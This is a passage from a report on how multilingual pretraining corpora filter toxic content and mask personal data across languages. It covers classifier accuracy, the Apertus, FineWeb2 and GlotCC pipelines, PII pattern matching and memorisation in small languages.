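Testing how well a classifier carries over to another language requires some labelled examples in that language. For MuTox, Meta hired professional annotators with native-level knowledge to label recordings in 30 languages. They listened to clips two to eight seconds long, 20,000 each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of the other languages. For each clip, they noted whether it contained profanity, hate speech, pornographic language, or threats and bullying. If it did, they also noted the offending words, or an aggressive tone or veiled threat. Harmless slang and remarks such as "I hate this movie!" didn't count as toxic.

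Toxic speech is rare, so annotators who listened to random recordings would have spent most of their time on harmless ones. Costa-jussà and colleagues therefore searched transcripts for likely candidates with the Toxicity-200 word lists and with Detoxify, a classifier that works in seven languages. For languages that Detoxify doesn't cover, they ran it on English versions of the same sentences. As a result, the dataset contains mostly the kinds of abuse that existing tools can detect. A Swahili insult that is missing from the list and sounds harmless in English translation could enter only through the random recordings that filled up each set.

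In some languages, annotators confirmed few of the candidate recordings as toxic. Only 38 of the 1,474 recordings in one Bengali test set are toxic, and the language with the fewest toxic training examples had 39. With such small numbers, results vary widely. On Hebrew transcripts, MuTox caught 3% of the toxic utterances in one test set and 70% in another. Swahili had the lowest AUC of any language in the larger test set, 0.67, but English reached only 0.75, so the differences between languages probably reflect how the researchers selected the recordings as well as how well the classifier handles each language.

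The labels made it possible to compare classifiers with word lists outside English. The MuTox classifier had an average F1 of 0.38 at a precision of about 30%, while the Toxicity-200 word lists had an F1 of 0.19 at a precision of 17%. The lists caught most profanity but did poorly on hate speech and threats, where MuTox was much more consistent.

### Good test scores and bad filters

All the scores so far come from curated test sets. In 2022, Jansen and colleagues showed that such scores can be a poor guide to a filter's performance on the web. They worked with English text, so a shortage of data or tools for the language can't explain the problem.

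Researchers who wanted to find harmful documents in OSCAR began with tweets because they had trouble finding labelled data elsewhere. Their first dataset had 31,962 tweets, with about 13 harmless ones for each hateful one. They added a set of cyberbullying tweets, which brought the total to 79,654, slightly more than half of them harmful. They trained several classifiers, including simple statistical ones, a very fast one called FastText, and DistilBERT, a compact language model. The classifiers' F1 scores on tweets held back for testing ranged from 85% to 92%.

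Next they ran the classifiers on a gigabyte of ordinary OSCAR text. The simple ones needed so much preparation that the researchers gave up after four days. FastText finished in 42 seconds and DistilBERT in six and a half hours. Both labelled about three quarters of the documents harmful. The table compares these results with two later attempts.

| Method | Training text | F1 in testing | Share of OSCAR text flagged |
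|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Tweets | 91% | 78.7% |
| FastText | Tweets | 89% | 74.8% |
| FastText | Adult web pages, and harmless text from other sources | 91% | 65.4% |
| Perplexity | Adult web pages only | 99% | 1.01% |

The classifiers must have been much worse at recognising harmless text in web pages than in tweets, because the rarity of harmful pages can't by itself explain a flag rate of 75%. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, which would give it an F1 of about 90% on a balanced test set. If 1% of the documents in a corpus were harmful, it would flag about 11% of the corpus. Jansen and colleagues also attribute the high rate to the difference between the two kinds of text.

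They therefore retrained FastText on 3,292 OSCAR documents that the blocklist had marked as adult and 3,420 harmless documents from sources such as Wikipedia, YouTube subtitles and the Enron emails. F1 rose slightly, but the classifier still flagged 65.4% of the corpus. This time the problem was probably the harmless examples. Only the harmful documents came from the web crawl, so FastText could score well by learning to distinguish web pages from other text, and it would then flag most ordinary web pages.

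The perplexity method flags documents that resemble known adult text, so it needs no harmless examples for training. The researchers trained it on 23,702 adult documents and thought the share of documents it flagged was realistic. But the harmless documents in the test set again came from outside the crawl, so the F1 of 99% is not very reliable.

The method found all 28 documents that the blocklist had marked as adult in a file that had supplied some of the training documents, but only 4 of 31 in a file that had supplied none. A filter can evidently flag a plausible share of a corpus and still miss most of the pages it was built to find. Jansen and colleagues suspect that adult text varies a lot across the corpus and that the model had learned only the kinds in the files it trained on. The method also flagged 1,225 unmarked documents in the second file, and they don't report that anyone read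 them.

Jansen and colleagues suggest that the method could work in 35 of OSCAR's languages, since it requires only adult text in each. This seems optimistic. They trained their model on about 140 megabytes of adult text, and an earlier version trained on 14 megabytes reached an F1 of only 78%. OSCAR has 140 megabytes or more of text marked as adult in just four languages: English, Swedish, Russian and French. It has 176 kilobytes in Lao and 11 kilobytes in Amharic.

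HarmFormer was trained on web pages, so it avoids the mismatch between tweets and web pages. OmniTOX was trained on short snippets of speech, and its published AUC was measured on similar snippets. It could well produce far more false alarms on shopping sites and local news than that figure suggests, even in languages where it does well on speech. Anyone considering it as a web filter could check this by running it on a few hundred random pages in each language and having a speaker of that language read the pages it flags.

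### Why more data may not be enough

*Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 people who build tools for detecting harmful content, or language models more generally, mostly for the low-resource languages Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. Many work at universities, and others at start-ups, moderation contractors and companies such as Meta and TikTok. They want more labelled text, but they describe several problems that it would not solve by itself.

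Some problems arise before the text reaches a classifier. Most language models first cut words into pieces according to how often strings of letters occur, which suits English better than languages that stack suffixes, such as Quechua. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", combines *rima* ("speak") with endings for the future tense and for emphasis. Software that cuts such words in the wrong places hides those parts from the model. One Quechua linguist said that results improved significantly when her team used a tool that split words according to the grammar instead. In Tamil, software that reduces words to their roots can turn a word for nipples, which is common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout". People also mix Tamil and English in the same sentence, and tools built for either language handle the mixture badly.

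Labelling is also difficult because recognising abuse often requires knowledge that outsiders lack. A researcher who works on Tamil said that people in India use "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear burqas, and that "you are my sweetheart" can be part of a harassment campaign. Her team recognised both because it included activists and women who had received such messages. Speakers of different dialects may also label the same sentence differently, and standard training methods reduce their answers to a single label. More labels from people without the relevant knowledge could make a classifier more confident without making it better. One person in the industry said that their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to Swahili dialects they didn't understand.

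These are the views of 22 people, and the study didn't measure how much each problem affects accuracy. OmniTOX is evidence against the most pessimistic reading, because a better general-purpose encoder improved detection in almost every language tested, without special treatment for any of them. But no one has tested it on Quechua, and its 30 languages don't include Tamil.

The interviews also suggest why the data remains scarce. Meta, X and Reddit have restricted researchers' access to posts, and TikTok offers access only to researchers in the United States and Europe. Quechua speakers label texts as volunteers, so a dataset takes months, and researchers in Kenya and Tanzania said they couldn't buy the computer chips they needed locally. Hateful language also keeps changing. A Tanzanian professor told Shahid and colleagues that people spread hatred during Kenya's 2007–08 election crisis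 with the word *madoadoa* ("spots"), but had switched to a phrase from a popular song by the 2022 election. A classifier trained on the older posts would not have learned to flag that phrase.

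## Which languages large corpora filter, and why the rest are left alone

A site blocklist works on pages in any language, while word lists and toxicity classifiers work only in the languages they were built for. Builders of large multilingual corpora therefore tend to apply a blocklist to every language and a toxicity filter to a few or none.

The table compares six multilingual corpora with GigaVerbo-v2, a Portuguese-only corpus that gives an idea of what a team can do when it concentrates on one language. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tucano 2 Cool* how they built it to train a family of small Portuguese models. FineWeb2 and GlotCC count a language once for each script, so their totals are somewhat higher than the number of languages.

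| Corpus | Languages | Pages from adult sites | Toxicity filter | Languages it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mC4 | 101 | No site list reported | Deletes pages containing a listed word | At most 26 |
| OSCAR 23.01 | 152 | Labelled, kept | None | – |
| *GlotCC* | 1,275 | Labelled, kept | Deletes text containing listed adult words | Mostly Chinese |
| FineWeb2 | 1,868 | Deleted | None | – |
| *Apertus* training data | 1,811 | Deleted (by FineWeb2) | Deletes the top-scoring 5% | 9 |
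| Common Corpus | 9 large, many small | No site list reported; little web text | Classifier for historical texts | 9 |
| GigaVerbo-v2 | 1 | Deleted | Sets aside high-scoring documents | Portuguese |

Penedo and colleagues' blocklist for FineWeb2 covers every language but still lets some pornography through. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, found several groups of documents consisting of adult spam. Anyone who trains a model on FineWeb2 gets such pages unless they add their own filter.

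Common Corpus has a different gap. It consists mostly of government documents, scientific papers, computer code, and old books and newspapers. Langlais and colleagues used the Celadon classifier on the old texts, which include collections in Danish, Swedish, Czech, Serbian, Greek and Luxembourgish. Celadon's training data contained none of these languages.

### Nine languages out of 1,811

The developers of Apertus, most of them at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 40% of the training data is not in English. They set out to meet European rules on training data and published their filtering code, so outsiders can see which languages they filtered.

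The developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. Each classifier scored the documents in its language, and they removed the 5% with the highest scores.

*Apertus* also states that the developers did no quality or toxicity filtering beyond the 20 languages with the most text, because the available text drops off quickly after that. These are the languages of FineWeb2-HQ, a version of FineWeb2 in which a classifier selects well-structured, informative pages. Only eight of the 20 also had a toxicity classifier. The ninth toxicity classifier was for English, which FineWeb2 leaves out because its builders published English separately. Besides English, then, eight languages had both filters, 12 had only the quality filter, and the remaining 1,790 or so had neither.

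The quality filter probably removes some abuse too. In the 20 languages, the developers kept the highest-scoring third of the pages for most of the training and the highest-scoring tenth towards the end. Few forum quarrels would score high enough to be kept at either stage, but a carefully written hateful essay might.

Even in English, the developers did not apply the toxicity filter to two large collections that other classifiers had already selected for educational value. These collections supplied the English web text in the first, fourth and fifth of five training stages, so the filter affected only some of the English text in the second and third.

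The Apertus developers evidently filtered the nine languages for which they had convenient labels. Arnett and colleagues had published toxicity labels in nine languages, and the Apertus list is the same except that it has Chinese in place of Latin. Nothing about these languages suggests that they needed filtering most. Russian is not on the list, and a shortage of text can't explain why, since FineWeb2 has more than 600 million Russian documents. Labelled Russian comments also exist, and a classifier trained on such data did very well in Bell and colleagues' tests.

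### What the Apertus classifiers learned to remove

Apertus's developers borrowed the Llama 3.1 scores that were used to train Celadon. Most of the scored text comes from books and newspapers of the 18th and 19th centuries. Four of the scales measure kinds of bias and one measures violence. Sexual harassment counts as gender-based bias, but no scale measures pornography, so Apertus relies on FineWeb2's blocklist to keep pornography out in most languages, including most of the nine.

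Chinese is a partial exception. Its labels come from SWSR, a dataset of comments from the social network Weibo, and *Apertus* describes them as covering "sexuality-related toxicity". But SWSR was built to detect sexism, so it may not help much with pornography either.

Llama 3.1 labelled roughly half the texts that Arnett and colleagues used to train Celadon as having some toxicity. About 36% of all the texts scored above 0 for violence, compared with 12% for religious bias, the next most common kind. Llama 3.1 was oversensitive to violence, so a classifier trained on its scores could well flag war reporting and history.

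Because toxic examples were scarce, Apertus's developers counted a text as toxic if its five scores added up to more than 0. Arnett and colleagues, who collected the labels, used the same scores but kept a text if its total was 3 or less, unless it had the maximum score of 3 on a single scale. Many of the texts used as toxic examples to train the Apertus classifiers are therefore ones that Arnett and colleagues would have kept.

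The classifiers were also trained mainly on old print but applied to modern web pages. A classifier trained on web text had done badly on historical documents, and there is little reason to expect the reverse to work better. The developers chose the version of each classifier that did best on held-out examples from the same labelled data, and their account of the filter includes no test on web pages. It is therefore unknown how much harmful text the filter removed, even in the nine languages.

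### The arithmetic of a fixed 5% cut

Removing a fixed share of documents limits how well any classifier can do. Suppose a filter removes 5,000 of 100,000 documents in one language. If 1% of the documents (1,000) are harmful, even a perfect classifier would remove 4,000 harmless documents along with them, so at least 80% of what the filter removes is harmless. If 20% (20,000) are harmful, a perfect classifier would remove 5,000 of them and leave 15,000, so at least 75% of the harmful documents stay in the corpus.

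If prevalence *p* is below 5%, the filter's precision can't exceed *p*/5%. If *p* is above 5%, its recall can't exceed 5%/*p*. The 5% cut is right only where prevalence is close to 5%. Mendu and colleagues' estimate for English web pages, 4.1%, is fairly close, but even with a perfect classifier, 18% of the deleted pages would be harmless. Nothing suggests that prevalence is the same in Polish and Chinese.

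Real classifiers do worse than these limits. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 documents are harmful and that 60% of the harmful ones score in the top 5%. A filter that removes the top 5% then discards 600 harmful documents and 4,400 harmless ones, and leaves 400 harmful ones in the corpus.

Removing a fixed share does have advantages. A score of 0.8 from the Polish classifier need not mean the same as 0.8 from the Dutch one, and ranking documents within each language avoids having to choose nine separate cut-offs. A fixed share also limits the damage from a bad classifier. Jansen and colleagues trained classifiers on tweets, and these flagged about three quarters of ordinary web text. A 5% limit would have prevented anyone from deleting that much.

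Corrêa and colleagues used a score threshold instead. They had Qwen2.5-32B, a large language model, rate the toxicity of 700,000 documents on a five-point scale, then trained a smaller Portuguese classifier on the ratings. The rated documents were a random sample from every source in the corpus, so the classifier learned from the same kinds of text it later filtered. Documents scoring above 3 went into a separate subset. The subset held 2.9 million documents, about 0.8% of the total, and the main corpus held 372 million.

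If 0.8% were the true prevalence of harmful documents, a 5% cut on the same corpus would remove at least five harmless documents for every harmful one. The 0.8% figure is only a rough guide, because the classifier's F1 was 0.70 when the builders reduced the five levels to two, a threshold above 3 catches only the more serious cases, and a blocklist and quality rules had already removed some harmful pages. Unlike a fixed percentage cut, a threshold can remove more from a language with more toxic text, provided that the scores measure toxicity accurately in that language. Checking this requires labelled documents in the language.

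### The argument from scarcity

The main argument for leaving small corpora unfiltered is that their text is too scarce to lose. Arnett and colleagues, writing about historical texts in the public domain, argue that someone with a huge web corpus can delete everything remotely toxic and still have enough to train a model, but someone with a small collection can't. They consider removing too much almost as harmful as removing too little. The builders of the Japanese web corpus could knowingly block many harmless sites because they still had 173 million pages afterwards.

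Many of these corpora are tiny. Of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs, 642 have 100 documents or fewer. In GlotCC, the median is 14 documents.

A toxicity filter doesn't delete documents at random, so even a 5% cut can remove much of one kind of text. Suppose a language has 1,000 documents, of which 800 are Bible chapters and Wikipedia articles and 200 come from forums, blogs and news sites. If all 50 deleted documents come from the 200, the corpus loses a quarter of its everyday writing. A classifier that is oversensitive to violence might delete Old Testament battles instead, which would do less damage but also no good.

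Rules designed for large languages can fail badly in small ones. Abadji and colleagues changed OSCAR's language identification to label whole documents instead of single lines, and the Alemannic German corpus shrank by 95%, from 7 megabytes to 360 kilobytes. Most of the missing lines were in documents that the software now labelled as German. The loss was a side effect of a change that made sense for other languages, not the result of a harm filter.

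Wrongly blocked sites are also harder to notice in a small language. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, which describes the approach FineWeb2's blocklist follows, reports that the dataset's builders looked for mistakes only among addresses with more than 4,000 matches. A wrongly listed news site with 500 pages would not be checked, even though it could be one of the main sources of text in a small language.

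Finally, corpus builders often have nobody who can check the result. GlotCC's builders audited up to 20 pages in each of 653 languages. They couldn't find native speakers for so many languages, so they looked for clues such as country flags, language codes in the web address and the name of the language in the text. These clues can help confirm that a page is in the right language, but they can't show whether it insults somebody.

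### How far scarcity justifies doing nothing

The argument against filtering is strongest for the smallest corpora. These contain mostly religious text and Wikipedia articles, so a filter would have little to remove and could easily remove harmless text. The argument is much weaker for the 203 language-script pairs in FineWeb2 with at least 10,000 documents, such as Hindi, which has more than 20 million.

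The claim that smaller languages had too little text to filter also fits poorly with what Apertus's developers did next. To keep the languages in proportion after discarding two thirds of the pages in the top 20, they took a random third of the documents in every other language, and later a random tenth. At each stage, then, they left out most of the text in those languages. In all but the smallest, they could have first dropped the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores and still drawn the same number from the rest.

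One reasonable worry is that a bad classifier would systematically remove forums, dialect writing or reports of violence, whereas a random third preserves the mix of text. But this worry is about the classifier's accuracy, and having more text wouldn't resolve it.

FineWeb2 also deleted a lot of text from small languages when there was a way to tell whether this helped. In about a third of its languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of the words that distinguish the language from others. FineWeb2 removed those documents unless the web address suggested that the language was right. Speakers checked three languages, and the share of documents in the right language rose by almost 30% in some cases. FineWeb2 also discarded much of its Swahili text during language identification because the resulting test models did better. Most of these languages have no comparable checks for toxicity.

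The lack of checks is also an argument against leaving a language unfiltered, because a builder who can't measure false alarms can't measure how much abuse remains either. A harmful page can also have a disproportionate effect on training if the builder repeats it. Penedo and colleagues recommend repeating some documents up to ten times, depending on how many copies the crawl contained and how often documents with that many copies passed the quality rules. These rules don't detect abuse, so a fluent hateful page copied by many sites could be repeated too.

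### Labelling without deleting

Corpus builders can avoid some of this by labelling suspicious documents and leaving them in. OSCAR gives each document a list of labels, for instance that it is very short, contains few letters or comes from an adult site. Abadji and colleagues call such labels "non-destructive filters". Because a wrong label deletes nothing, corpus builders can use stricter rules.

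GlotCC's builders followed the same policy for adult sites but were less cautious with their list of adult words. They examined samples from languages in each script and concluded that most of their quality warnings indicated bad text or a wrong language label. They then deleted text with those warnings, including text that matched the word list. They also say that the lack of tools for removing adult content is a considerable problem for some languages, and they advise users to evaluate the corpus before using it.

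Labels protect a model only if developers act on them, and developers who can't read a language have little basis for deciding what to remove. Many will presumably train on everything. Apertus's developers took more care over toxicity than most, but they used FineWeb2 unchanged in the smaller languages. According to *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, the FineWeb2 release flags documents that match a profanity list, so Apertus's developers could have acted on those flags in the languages the list covers.

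Deleting every labelled document is not a good alternative because labels can cover a large share of a corpus. OSCAR's length labels, for example, apply to about half of all Czech documents. Labels can also be missing for the same languages that lack filters. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes another large multilingual collection, notes that its labels for types of text are not available in every language.

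GigaVerbo-v2's approach seems better. Its builders left toxic documents out of the main corpus but published them as a separate subset, partly for research on detecting toxicity. Developers get the filtered version by default and can restore any documents that were removed by mistake. FineWeb2's builders also published the text from before their quality filtering, but not the pages that the blocklist had removed.

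Arnett and colleagues propose keeping toxic text in altered form. Celadon first flags suspicious texts, taking about five minutes per 100,000 on one GPU, compared with nearly three and a half hours for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 then adds a content warning to mildly toxic texts, explaining in the language of the text what is objectionable. It rewrites the worst texts to remove the toxicity while keeping as much of the style as possible. This preserves nearly all of a small corpus, but it requires a model that writes the language well. In a language with 1,000 documents online, a clumsy rewrite could harm the corpus more than the original toxic text.

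### Whether annotation models can reach small languages

Labelling billions of documents used to require either a crude rule or a separate classifier for each language. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) presents three small language models that label documents in 57 languages. The models fill in 18 fields for each document, including a five-level content safety rating, a yes-or-no flag for personal data, and a one-sentence description in English. They were trained on labels that larger commercial models produced using an 8,000-word manual.

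Idahl and colleagues have released labels for more than three billion documents. Each record includes the document's identifier from the original corpus, so anyone can match the labels to the text without downloading a new version. Someone could add Hausa labels to FineWeb2 in the same way, years after its release. But so far the labels mainly cover English and 14 European languages. For FineWeb2, they cover German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish.

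Computing power is no longer a serious obstacle to filtering small languages. The largest of the three models, with four billion parameters, labels a million documents in about 10.3 hours on one H100, a common data-centre chip. FineWeb2 has 1,665 language-script pairs with fewer than 10,000 documents each. Going by the size bands Penedo and colleagues give, these pairs contain at most about 3.5 million documents in total. If the documents are typical in length, one H100 could label them all in about a day and a half.

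It is much less certain that the labels would be accurate. Idahl and colleagues compared the models' labels for 3,000 documents with those of Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model from Google. The largest model scored 0.779 on a combined measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, and outscored much larger general-purpose models. But nobody compared the labels with human judgements, and models trained on the output of large commercial models could share Gemini's mistakes.

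The test also provides little information about any single language. If its mix of languages resembles the training data, where about 35% of the documents are English, each of the other 56 languages has around 35 test documents. At a prevalence of 4%, only one or two of those would be harmful. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that their samples for each language may be too small, and that the labels may be less consistent in underrepresented languages. They also have not tested whether filtering with the labels produces a better model.

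The more basic problem is that propella-1 doesn't support most small languages. It is built on Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119 languages, so its developers could perhaps extend it to several dozen more. That would still leave out well over a thousand of FineWeb2's languages, and Qwen3 was presumably trained on very little text in most of them. The English descriptions would let a corpus builder skim documents in a language they can't read, but a model that fails to recognize a Quechua insult will probably leave it out of the description too.

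Small corpora have the advantage that people can read the suspicious part. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, the top-scoring 5% is 50 documents, and one speaker could read them in a few hours and keep the harmless ones. The Slovak audit is an example of how to ask for such work responsibly. The researchers warned their native-speaking annotator about explicit content and said they could skip any document or stop at any time. In Hindi, the same 5% would be about a million documents, so a corpus builder would have to rely on a classifier, but could first test it on a sample labelled by Hindi speakers.

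## Finding and masking personal data

Toxicity filters delete or label whole pages, but masking replaces only the personal data on a page. Software can find personal data by searching for fixed patterns, such as the form of an email address, or by using a trained model to pick out the names of people and places (named-entity recognition). FineWeb2, GlotCC and Apertus used only fixed patterns, and only for a few kinds of personal data that look the same in every language.

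### Fixed patterns

A fixed pattern, or regular expression, specifies which characters a string must contain and in what order. *SantaCoder* (2023), which describes a code-writing model, gives the patterns its developers used. Their email pattern requires a run of characters without spaces or most punctuation, an @ sign, a second run, a full stop, and an ending of at least two characters that starts with a letter. Their pattern for the older kind of IP address requires four numbers from 0 to 255, separated by full stops. Neither pattern contains English words, so both work on Swahili or Quechua text.

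Writing systems still matter a little. The email pattern allows Chinese characters directly next to an address, because Chinese has no spaces between words, but it doesn't allow Thai or Burmese characters there. Fixing this would require a small change to the pattern and no labelled data.

Bank account numbers in the international IBAN format are also easy to find. Each starts with a two-letter country code and two check digits. To check one, software moves the first four characters to the end, turns the letters into numbers (A becomes 10, B becomes 11 and so on) and divides the result by 97. The remainder is 1 for every valid IBAN but for only about one in 97 random strings. Banks in Kenya, Tanzania and India don't use IBANs, which are mostly European and Middle Eastern, so searching for them does little to protect people who write in Swahili or Hindi.

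Other identifiers depend much more on the country. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) separates universal patterns, such as the one for IP addresses, from local ones, such as those for India's Aadhaar number and Belgium's national number. Somebody has to write each local pattern. Telephone numbers vary in length and prefix, and people group the digits differently. Burmese writers often use Burmese digits, which a pattern for 0 to 9 won't match. A looser pattern that accepts any long string of digits finds more phone numbers but also matches prices, dates and order numbers. *GlotCC* reports leaving phone numbers unmasked because patterns for them produce too many false matches.

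*The Moltbook Files* (2026), which describes posts from a social network for AI agents, uses a masking recipe with American defaults. The recipe's only patterns for national identity numbers match two American ones, the Social Security number and a taxpayer number, which account for 555 of the 13,373 items masked. A Kenyan identity number would probably have stayed in the data. The recipe also finds passwords only where they follow the English word "password" or an abbreviation of it.

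### Names and places

Names have no fixed form. A named-entity recogniser labels each word in a sentence as part of the name of a person, place or organisation, or as none of these. It learns from sentences in which people have marked the names, so it needs labelled text in the target language or in languages similar enough for what it learns to carry over.

In English, a capital letter is a strong clue to a name, but the scripts used for Amharic, Hindi and Thai have no capitals. Grammar can also change a name. In isiZulu, *Thabo* becomes *uThabo* as the subject of a sentence and *kuThabo* in "to Thabo". Software that matched only whole words against a list of first names would miss both forms. Most Ethiopians use their father's name where English speakers would use a family name, so a rule that looks for a first name followed by a known surname doesn't help much. *Scalable multilingual PII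 annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) lists diverse scripts, word splitting and ambiguous context among the main difficulties, and notes particular gaps in languages whose words take many forms. It also cites a detector for Luganda, a Ugandan language, as evidence that the task is possible with very little data.

Postal addresses combine both problems. Some consist of a street and house number, but many people live on streets without numbers and describe their home by a nearby shop or mosque. In Tanzania, letters often go to a post office box, abbreviated in Swahili as *S.L.P.*, which a pattern for "P.O. Box" won't match.

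### A Swahili example

The following invented passage could appear on a school's website:

> Mwalimu Neema Mushi anaishi Mtaa wa Mwembeni, nyumba namba 14, Moshi. Mpigie simu 0700 000 000 au mwandikie kwa neema@example.com. Namba yake ya kitambulisho ni 19850412-00000-00000-00.

In English, this reads, "The teacher Neema Mushi lives in Mwembeni Street, house number 14, Moshi. Call her on 0700 000 000 or write to her at neema@example.com. Her identity number is 19850412-00000-00000-00."

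| Item | FineWeb2 and Apertus patterns | Tanzanian patterns | Swahili name recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Masked | – | – |
| Telephone number | Left in | Caught | – |
| Identity number | Left in | Caught | – |
| Neema Mushi | Left in | – | Probably caught |
| Street and house number | Left in | – | Perhaps the street name |
| Moshi (the town) | Left in | – | Probably caught |

The recogniser has to rely on context to identify names, because *neema* is also the ordinary Swahili word for "grace" and *moshi* means "smoke". Tanzanian identity numbers are particularly revealing because they begin with the holder's date of birth.

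FineWeb2's rules remove the email address and would remove a public IP address. They leave private IP addresses in place, since home and office networks reuse them and they identify nobody. Apertus's developers also searched for IBANs, but the passage has none, so a reader of either version could still learn who the teacher is, where she lives, how to phone her and when she was born. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026), a report on an Italian language model, acknowledges that names and phone numbers may remain in FineWeb2 and mentions a form for requesting removal. The form helps only people who know that their details are in the corpus.

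Masking personal data covers far more languages than toxicity filtering does, because Apertus's developers could run the same three patterns on web text in every language.

### How accurate the detectors are

In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on documents written by a language model in 25 languages, counting national variants such as Canadian French separately. The documents contain 51 kinds of personal data. Two annotators checked 510 of the labelled items and agreed with the labels for type and position about 99% of the time. The detectors ran on 1,000 documents, 40 in each language, partly because the largest models are expensive to run.

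The table gives each detector's F1 and its recall on the most sensitive details, such as health, religion, criminal record and date of birth. A detection counts as correct if it overlaps the right words and has the right type.

| Detector | How it works | F1 | Recall on sensitive details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Fixed patterns and a name recogniser | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | Small multilingual model that finds the types a user names | 0.320 | 0.42 |
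| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Model trained to label personal data | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | Large language model with instructions | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Large language model with instructions | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, is the closest of the five to what corpus builders use. Its score is so low partly because it found almost nothing for many of the 51 types, presumably those it has no rules for. It also found only 2% of partial items, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, while Claude found 84%. The two large models led in every language, and newer ones would probably do better.

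All the detectors performed poorly on parts of names. The test data may be partly responsible, because it failed its creators' own check on splitting full names, particularly those with patronymics, compound surnames or an unusual order. A detector could therefore be marked wrong for correctly splitting an Icelandic-style or Ethiopian-style name.

These scores are probably a poor guide to web pages in small languages. The documents average 24 items of personal data each, far more than most web pages, so precision on a real crawl would be lower. The languages, which include Hindi, Thai and Turkish, all have a lot of text online, and none are from sub-Saharan Africa.

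Rajgarhia and colleagues tested a three-stage method in 13 pairings of language and country. First, local patterns find numbers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o finds names, addresses, usernames and passwords. Second, GPT-4o uses context to choose the most likely label when a number matches several patterns, which happens often because there are more than 300 types of personal data. Third, the software drops overlapping matches, such as an "age" of 24 inside "24 Lincoln Avenue", and GPT-4o checks whether short numbers really are ages or card security codes. F1 rose from 0.511 after the first stage to 0.585 after the second and 0.657 after the third, so resolving conflicting and false matches improved detection considerably.

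The full system found 60.5% of the personal data, compared with 43.7% for GPT-4o alone and 36.2% for ordinary name recognisers. In Polish, the three F1 scores were 0.60, 0.49 and 0.26. The recognisers label only people, places, organisations and a miscellaneous category, so they could not identify a tax number as such. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they find names. Rajgarhia and colleagues use "low-resource" for any language with little public labelled data for the task, which includes Polish, Swedish and Hindi. Experts wrote the test texts and inserted invented details.

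Neither study tested Swahili. A Swahili name recogniser is feasible because MasakhaNER, a dataset for African languages, includes Swahili text with labelled names. But on its own it would leave the teacher's phone and identity numbers in place.

### What false matches cost

Suppose a corpus contains 2,000 telephone numbers and 20,000 other strings of similar length. A loose pattern that matches 90% of the telephone numbers and 20% of the other strings would mask 1,800 telephone numbers and 4,000 other strings, a precision of 31%.

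Wrongly masking an order number seems tolerable in ordinary prose because the sentence around it stays intact, whereas wrongly deleting a page removes all its text. GlotCC's reason for not masking phone numbers is therefore weaker than it looks, at least for forums and classified ads. Masking errors would do more harm in an encyclopedia, because the model should learn population figures and dates.

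*Apertus* reports leaving code and mathematical data unmasked because false matches are common there. A software version such as 2.10.4.1 has the same form as an IP address, and replacing it can break a program. Masking digits in a calculation removes part of its content.

Masking names would do the most damage in the smallest corpora, which consist mostly of religious text and Wikipedia articles. A perfect name recogniser would remove Moses, Jerusalem and most Wikipedia article subjects, and protect hardly anyone. A useful tool would have to distinguish private people from public figures, which is harder than finding names. Starting with phone and identity numbers makes more sense, because a few local patterns would cover most of them and they rarely matter to the meaning of a page.

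### Whether small corpora make memorisation more likely

Personal details in training data become a greater problem if a model memorises them and repeats them to strangers. *Shared Path* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-2 reproduced even strings that occurred only once in its training data. Models are more likely to reproduce text that occurs repeatedly.

The risk is probably higher in small languages. Developers often repeat small corpora during training to balance the mixture, and Penedo and colleagues recommend repeating some documents in FineWeb2. Deduplication compares whole pages, so a nurse's phone number at the foot of 500 different pages on a clinic's website would survive it. If no other website in the language mentions the nurse, the model also sees no other text following her name.

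None of this guarantees a higher risk. English websites repeat contact details too, and the number of repetitions probably matters more than their share of a corpus. Religious text and encyclopedia articles contain few private phone numbers. Apertus's developers used only a sample of the documents in most small languages, which makes repetition less likely.

Luo and colleagues measured memorisation in 95 languages, using models trained on mC4 or a filtered version of it. They gave each model the start of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 15 tokens exactly. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, did so for 1% to 1.6% of passages, depending on how much text they gave it.

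Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.13 between the amount of text in a language and exact memorisation in a model trained on 101 languages. They then compared languages that the model represents similarly, using a score from −1 to 1 that is negative when the language with less text tends to have more of it memorised. The score was −0.24 for exact memorisation and −0.56 for a measure based on the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation. But the three mT5 models showed almost no such pattern for exact memorisation, with scores between −0.15 and 0.12. The researchers also removed passages with long strings of digits before testing, which would exclude many phone and identity numbers.

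*Memorization is Language-Sensitive* (Satvaty, Visman et al., 2025) compares how much four small models, trained mostly on English, memorised the same texts in English and in Dutch, Slovenian, Polish and Czech translation. The models memorised the non-English versions more than the English when the text was part of pretraining, but less when the researchers added it in a later round of training. The pretraining result is the relevant one for this report, though the text came from European Parliament debates, not personal pages.

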